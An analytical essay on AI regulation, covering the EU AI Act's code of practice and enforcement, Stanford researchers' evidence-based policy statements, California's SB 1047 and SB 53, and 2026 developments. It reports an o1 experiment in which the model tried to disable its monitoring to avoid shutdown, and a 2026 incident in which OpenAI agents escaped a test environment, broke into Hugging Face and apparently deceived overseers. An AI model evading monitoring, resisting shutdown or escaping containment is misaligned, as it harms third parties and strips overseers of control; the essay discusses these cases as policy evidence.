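The Act states its duties broadly, so the European Commission appointed independent experts to write the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which explains how developers could meet those duties. It was published in July 2025. Bommasani was vice-chair of the group that worked on the transparency chapter. The Commission lists three groups for the safety and security chapter, and Schaake chaired one of them. Liang is not among the chairs or vice-chairs for either chapter. Companies, civil society and other experts commented on the code over several rounds, so it cannot be read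 as a Stanford text.

The code is voluntary. Georgetown University's CSET, a technology policy center, says regulators will presume that a company following it complies with the Act, which saves paperwork. The code states, however, that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show compliance another way.

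For signatories, the safety chapter closes much of the gap on outside testing. The final text requires companies to have independent evaluators assess models with systemic risk. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a company may skip this only if the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. The requirement was arguably the most disputed measure during drafting, and interface, a European think tank that supported it, described mounting opposition from industry.

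After release, a signatory must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to a version with the fewest safeguards, unless it can show that the model is similarly safe. It may not sue or shut out evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find, provided they follow rules on matters such as user data and public safety. It may normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. These protections are close to the safe harbor that Liang and others requested in 2024. But the signatory writes the criteria for choosing evaluators, whereas the December proposal would have had the AI Office certify them.

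The code does less to support reports from outsiders. Signatories must tell users and other third parties about any direct channels for reporting serious incidents to the company or the authorities. The companies must report within two days if their model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and within ten days for a death. The AI Office therefore gets information faster, but mostly from the firms it supervises.

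The public learns little from the code. According to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the transparency chapter is meant to inform regulators and companies that build on the models. Signatories to the safety chapter promise to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only "as necessary". They send the full model report to the AI Office by the time a model goes on sale, or in some cases up to 15 business days later. The company decides whether the risk is acceptable, so the code does not turn the Act into a licensing system.

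### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for developers took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order a company to fix a problem, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to make those models comply, according to Hill's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

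The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that on September 11, after several incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. European officials therefore have some of the blocking power that advocates of licensing want, though companies still don't need permission to release a model.

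The same rules introduced part of the lower tier Liang and his co-authors had proposed. Since August 2, chatbots must tell users they are dealing with AI, and AI-generated content must carry machine-readable marks, with a few months' grace for existing systems. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) still lists only one duty to publish information about the models themselves, the summary of training data.

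How well the Commission can use its powers depends partly on staff. Bommasani and colleagues warned in 2023 that enforcement would need technical talent. In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 people, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on its safety team. The safety chapter's drafters had recommended 100 for the safety team alone. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts across the office, subject to the 2027 budget.

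Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. This suggests that the office still relies on developers for such news and that the EU had no independent way of finding out. It does not show that OpenAI broke the code, because a blog post can appear before a five-day deadline runs out.

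The European Commission has since opened three reporting channels, but they only partly fill that gap. Anyone can use its *AI Act complaints tool* to complain about certain AI systems, but not about breaches of the Act's duties for foundation model developers. Those complaints go through the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), which is open only to companies that build products on the models. People with a professional connection to a developer can report anonymously through the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. An ordinary user or university researcher who finds a dangerous flaw in a model therefore has no dedicated way to complain about its developer.

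Even companies that can file a complaint may hesitate to do so. They must give their names, and according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, the accused developer can get access to the file. A small firm would have to weigh the complaint against its dependence on that developer's model.

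## Evidence standards in US federal and California policy

By 2024 the European Union had decided to regulate foundation models, but the United States had not. In the US, Liang and his colleagues therefore first had to address how much proof of danger a legislature should have before it imposes binding rules. They call their answer evidence-based AI policy, the view that scientific evidence should guide AI law and that the law should help produce more evidence.

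### Advice to the federal government

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave federal agencies a list of AI tasks with deadlines. Stanford researchers who tracked the agencies' work found swift progress and more transparency but warned about the next deadlines, according to a summary on researcher Kevin Klyman's Stanford HAI profile page. Liang does not appear to have taken part in the tracking.

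Under the same order, the US AI Safety Institute drafted voluntary guidelines on preventing the misuse of powerful models. On September 9, 2024, Bommasani, Wan and colleagues, including Liang, sent comments supporting the draft and asking for three improvements (Stanford HAI, *Stanford Response to US AISI RFC*, 2024).

They wanted developers to make their safety tests repeatable by releasing code, data and prompts where possible, because a written description is rarely enough. Only three of 14 major developers had run tests for deliberate misuse that outsiders could repeat. They also wanted more detail on the safe harbor for outside testers, such as a way to appeal an account ban, and better monitoring after release, including adverse event reporting.

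In their comments, Liang and his co-authors acknowledged how unreliable tests are. A model may score too high because its training data included the questions, or too low because nobody has yet found the best way to prompt it. In one study, changing only the format of the prompt shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. They therefore advised developers to treat a test result as a possible underestimate of what a model can do.

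Yet they also asked the institute to affirm that its guidelines should not discourage open release "absent evidence of marginal risk." This is hard to reconcile with their warning about tests, because if tests miss abilities, a lack of evidence is only weak reassurance about a model that nobody can withdraw once it is released.

### SB 1047 and the September 2024 statement

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. The bill went well beyond disclosure, though it would not have required developers to get a license. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, report safety incidents to the state and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass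 casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and the state's attorney general could have sued violators.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford colleague of Liang's, campaigned against the bill. She argued in Fortune (2024) that it would cripple academic research, which depends on open models, and that a "kill switch" would make this worse. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener pointed to amendments that limited key requirements to models the developer controls. This addresses much of Li's complaint, since a developer does not control a copy on a student's computer. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists the scope of the kill switch among several provisions that opponents misrepresented.

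Academics and company founders signed an *Open Letter* urging Governor Gavin Newsom to veto SB 1047. Liang is not among the 228 names on an archived copy. He does not appear to have taken a public position on the bill, and Li's opposition to it is not evidence that he opposed it too.

He did sign a more general statement, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, on September 24, days before Newsom's decision. In it, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard". The seventeen signatories defined neither phrase, so a reader could apply the standard to a ban on a model or to a rule requiring a company to report accidents. They mentioned SB 1047 only as an example of a debate without scientific consensus.

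Newsom vetoed the bill, saying that California's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". His wording is similar to the statement's, but there is no evidence that the statement influenced him.

The signatories wanted governments to promote research on marginal risk, more transparency, tests that give early warning of dangerous abilities, and stronger defenses against misuse. They thought a registry of capable models might help. They doubted the computing thresholds in Biden's order and the EU AI Act, saying no solid evidence supported the numbers.

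Their most original proposal was a blueprint that would match conditions to policy responses in advance. As a hypothetical example, experts might agree that if independent testers find a model can disable a power grid, its developer must restrict access until it fixes the problem. People could accept this rule even if they disagree about whether or when a model will have that ability. The signatories proposed four milestones: a list of risks, research on the marginal risk from each, a list of possible policies, and the blueprint itself.

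### The case against waiting for evidence

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make the main objection to this approach, arguing that legislators who demand strong evidence before regulating may postpone the rules that would produce it. Their case rests partly on companies' secrecy. For example, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong.

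Some of the evidence may never exist. Lawyers advise companies to be careful about putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the document in court. A company with no duty to assess and record risks therefore has a reason not to, and a legislature waiting for its records may never get them.

Existing evidence is skewed toward harms that are easy to measure and have happened before. Researchers can easily check whether a model insults a demographic group, but subtler bias is harder to detect. A good safety record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. AI companies employ or fund many of the researchers in the field, which may affect the questions they study.

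Casper and colleagues compare the demand for more proof to the tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. They quote S.J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

The comparison with tobacco is limited because tobacco companies were hiding evidence that their products were already killing people, while much of the debate over SB 1047 concerned harms that had not yet happened. The comparison is therefore a better argument for making companies disclose their internal records than for restricting their products.

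Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can be a good reason to postpone limits on what developers may do with AI, but they think it is a reason to adopt rules about how developers work. They list 15 goals for such rules. Developers could have to register their most advanced models, assess the risks, get an independent assessment, report incidents and document how they would shut a model down. They defend using computing thresholds to decide which companies the rules cover, because a company covered by mistake would only face extra paperwork. That is a fair argument for a company spending $100 million on a model, but a badly drafted rule could burden smaller developers.

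They also call the 2024 statement's milestones "unworkably vague". For example, a public database of AI risks already existed when the statement came out, so the first milestone had arguably been met before Liang and the others set it. The statement also mentions registration and incident reporting but gives regulators no particular role in either.

Their most personal criticism concerns the signatories' financial interests. Five of the seventeen, including Liang and Li, had company ties that the statement did not disclose. Liang had co-founded Together AI. In October 2024, the signatories added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but it did not name the companies. A conflict of interest does not make an argument wrong, but legislators should have known about this one because the statement urged caution about regulating an industry in which some signatories had a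 stake.

### The reply in *Science*

All seventeen signatories, with three new co-authors, published a revised position in *Science* in July 2025. They cited Casper and colleagues and conceded that people have at times used evidence-based policy to justify inaction or promote bad outcomes, giving tobacco and fossil fuels as examples. Bommasani, the lead author, said in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025) that the aim was to produce evidence faster and avoid "being paralyzed" by the lack of it.

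The phrase "highly committal policy" is gone. The article instead has six recommendations for governments:

- Give developers incentives to test models before release and to work with trusted outside testers. Both sides should disclose the testers' pay, time and access.
- Require major AI companies to tell governments, and especially the public, more about their safety practices.
- Monitor harm after release, including through adverse event reports.
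- Protect outside researchers who test models in good faith.
- Strengthen defenses that would help even without AI, such as software security and checks on suppliers of biological materials.
- Help scientists reach a consensus on AI risk, as the UN's climate panel does for global warming.

This answers the objection about disclosure, since the authors now want a legal duty to disclose without first requiring proof of catastrophe. They are more cautious about testing and ask only for incentives. A company under pressure to release a model could decide that the incentive isn't worth the delay.

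The objection also still applies to what happens once the evidence arrives. The authors again recommend "if-then" rules, which fiscal, climate and disaster policy already use, but they leave linking evidence to action for future work. Ten months earlier, most of them had proposed a blueprint for doing that. Without agreed conditions for action, opponents of a rule can respond to each new finding by asking for stronger evidence.

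### The California working group and SB 53

The three new co-authors had all worked on a report for California. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley to advise him on governing advanced AI. Bommasani and Carnegie's Scott Singer were the lead writers, and Liang was one of five senior advisors. The report's account of the industry's secrecy relies heavily on CRFM's 2024 transparency index, though it was not a CRFM document, since the contributors acted independently of their institutions.

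In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) took a broader view of evidence than the 2024 statement had, counting simulations, tests designed to provoke bad behavior and lessons from other industries. They pointed out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. They also cited an experiment in which OpenAI's o1 model, led to believe that it would be shut down for pursuing its goal, tried to disable its monitoring 5% of the time. They considered such results relevant to policy, though not evidence of an immediate danger.

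Between the March draft and the final version in June, they also added that there was growing evidence that AI could help novices with biological and other weapons, and that humans could lose control of it.

They summed up their approach as "trust but verify". Companies would publish their safety practices, and outside testers, whistleblowers and adverse event reports would help check them. They acknowledged that transparency alone is often not enough. For thresholds, they favored test results in laws against misuse and numbers of users in laws about wider social harm. They would use training compute at most as a first filter.

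The report did not endorse any bill, but Senator Scott Wiener drew on the working group's recommendations when he expanded SB 53 in July 2025, as he announced in the press release *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The bill became law that autumn and took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. In an earlier press release, Wiener said the bill would write into law safety practices that leading companies had already adopted voluntarily.

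SB 53 omits much of what made SB 1047 contentious, including the duty to prevent critical harm, the shutdown requirement and the annual audit. It is therefore much closer to the policies in Liang's papers. Its weakness is that it lets a company write its own safety plan without requiring an independent auditor to check the plan, although the working group had recommended outside evaluation.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie study with Singer as lead writer, describes SB 53 as meant to generate evidence for later laws. It concludes that California still needs better independent evaluation and must ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. Several of its authors helped write the 2025 report, so it is not an independent assessment. Liang was not among them.

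The three Stanford scholars had different roles. Li publicly opposed SB 1047 and then co-led the working group. Bommasani was the lead author or a lead writer of every major text. In Stanford HAI's *Fostering Effective Policy for a Brave New AI World* (2025), he suggested that market incentives might work better than regulation because they are more nimble and can outlast a change of government. Liang co-signed the statement and the article and advised on the report, but none of that shows that he shares Li's view of SB 1047 or Bommasani's view of markets.

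### What happened in 2026

Liang does not appear to have commented publicly on the year's AI incidents or on the federal government's interventions. These events test positions in the texts he signed, which he may no longer hold.

The July break-in at Hugging Face supports Liang's case for outside scrutiny. Two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, later published forensic reports on it. In a discussion summarized in Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?*, Stanford's Diyi Yang said that hundreds of OpenAI agents had worked together over an extended period. Her colleague Rob Reich was most worried by what looked like deliberate deception.

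The break-in also shows a gap in the *Science* article's recommendations. The agents escaped from a test environment, so the harm would not have been prevented by more testing before release alone, or by a licence that applied only to release. The California working group had come closer to addressing this problem when it argued that oversight should extend to testing inside companies, as biosecurity rules cover laboratory research that never leads to a product.

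The federal government had begun intervening a month earlier, on June 12, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* that Anthropic could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. The department let the models return on July 1. In August the administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for developers of the most advanced models but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

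Liang and his co-authors wanted nearly the opposite of an unpublished framework. Without a published one, developers and researchers cannot see what evidence leads the government to act, or argue that the criteria are wrong. The blueprint proposed in 2024 was worth writing because it could have supplied public criteria, but it was left unwritten.

Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* goes further and blames such improvisation on the absence of regulation. On this view, waiting for better evidence before legislating does not keep the government out of the industry, because alarmed officials will act without a law. This is a serious problem for the 2024 statement, which warned about the harm of premature laws but did not consider this harm of having none. However, it would be unfair to blame the statement for the outcome, because, as Axios' *AI+ Government* notes, the Trump administration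 had made opposition to AI regulation central to its agenda and had rescinded Biden-era rules.

Another criticism is that starting with transparency and adding binding rules later would take too long. The journalist Shakeel Hashim argued this in early 2026 in Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, then favored that sequence while predicting "powerful AI" within one or two years. Hashim pointed out that nearly three years had passed between the launch of ChatGPT and the passage of SB 53, a fairly light law, and he saw no reason to expect stricter rules in less than a year. Amodei has since come to support binding rules.

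Hashim did not mention Liang, who has not endorsed Amodei's timeline. But the 2024 statement predicted that much more powerful and risky models were "likely to emerge in the near future". Anyone who expects this needs to explain how lawmakers will turn evidence into rules quickly enough, and the statement offered only the blueprint as a way to do so.

Illinois has since gone further than California. Its law, signed in July 2026, is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The requirement fits both the *Science* article's call for outside scrutiny and Casper and colleagues' list, because an audit produces evidence without anyone first having to prove that a catastrophe is likely. But the audits do not start until 2028. Under SB 1047 they would have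 started in 2026, so auditors might already have been at work when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, though nobody can know whether they would have noticed the weaknesses that let the agents out.
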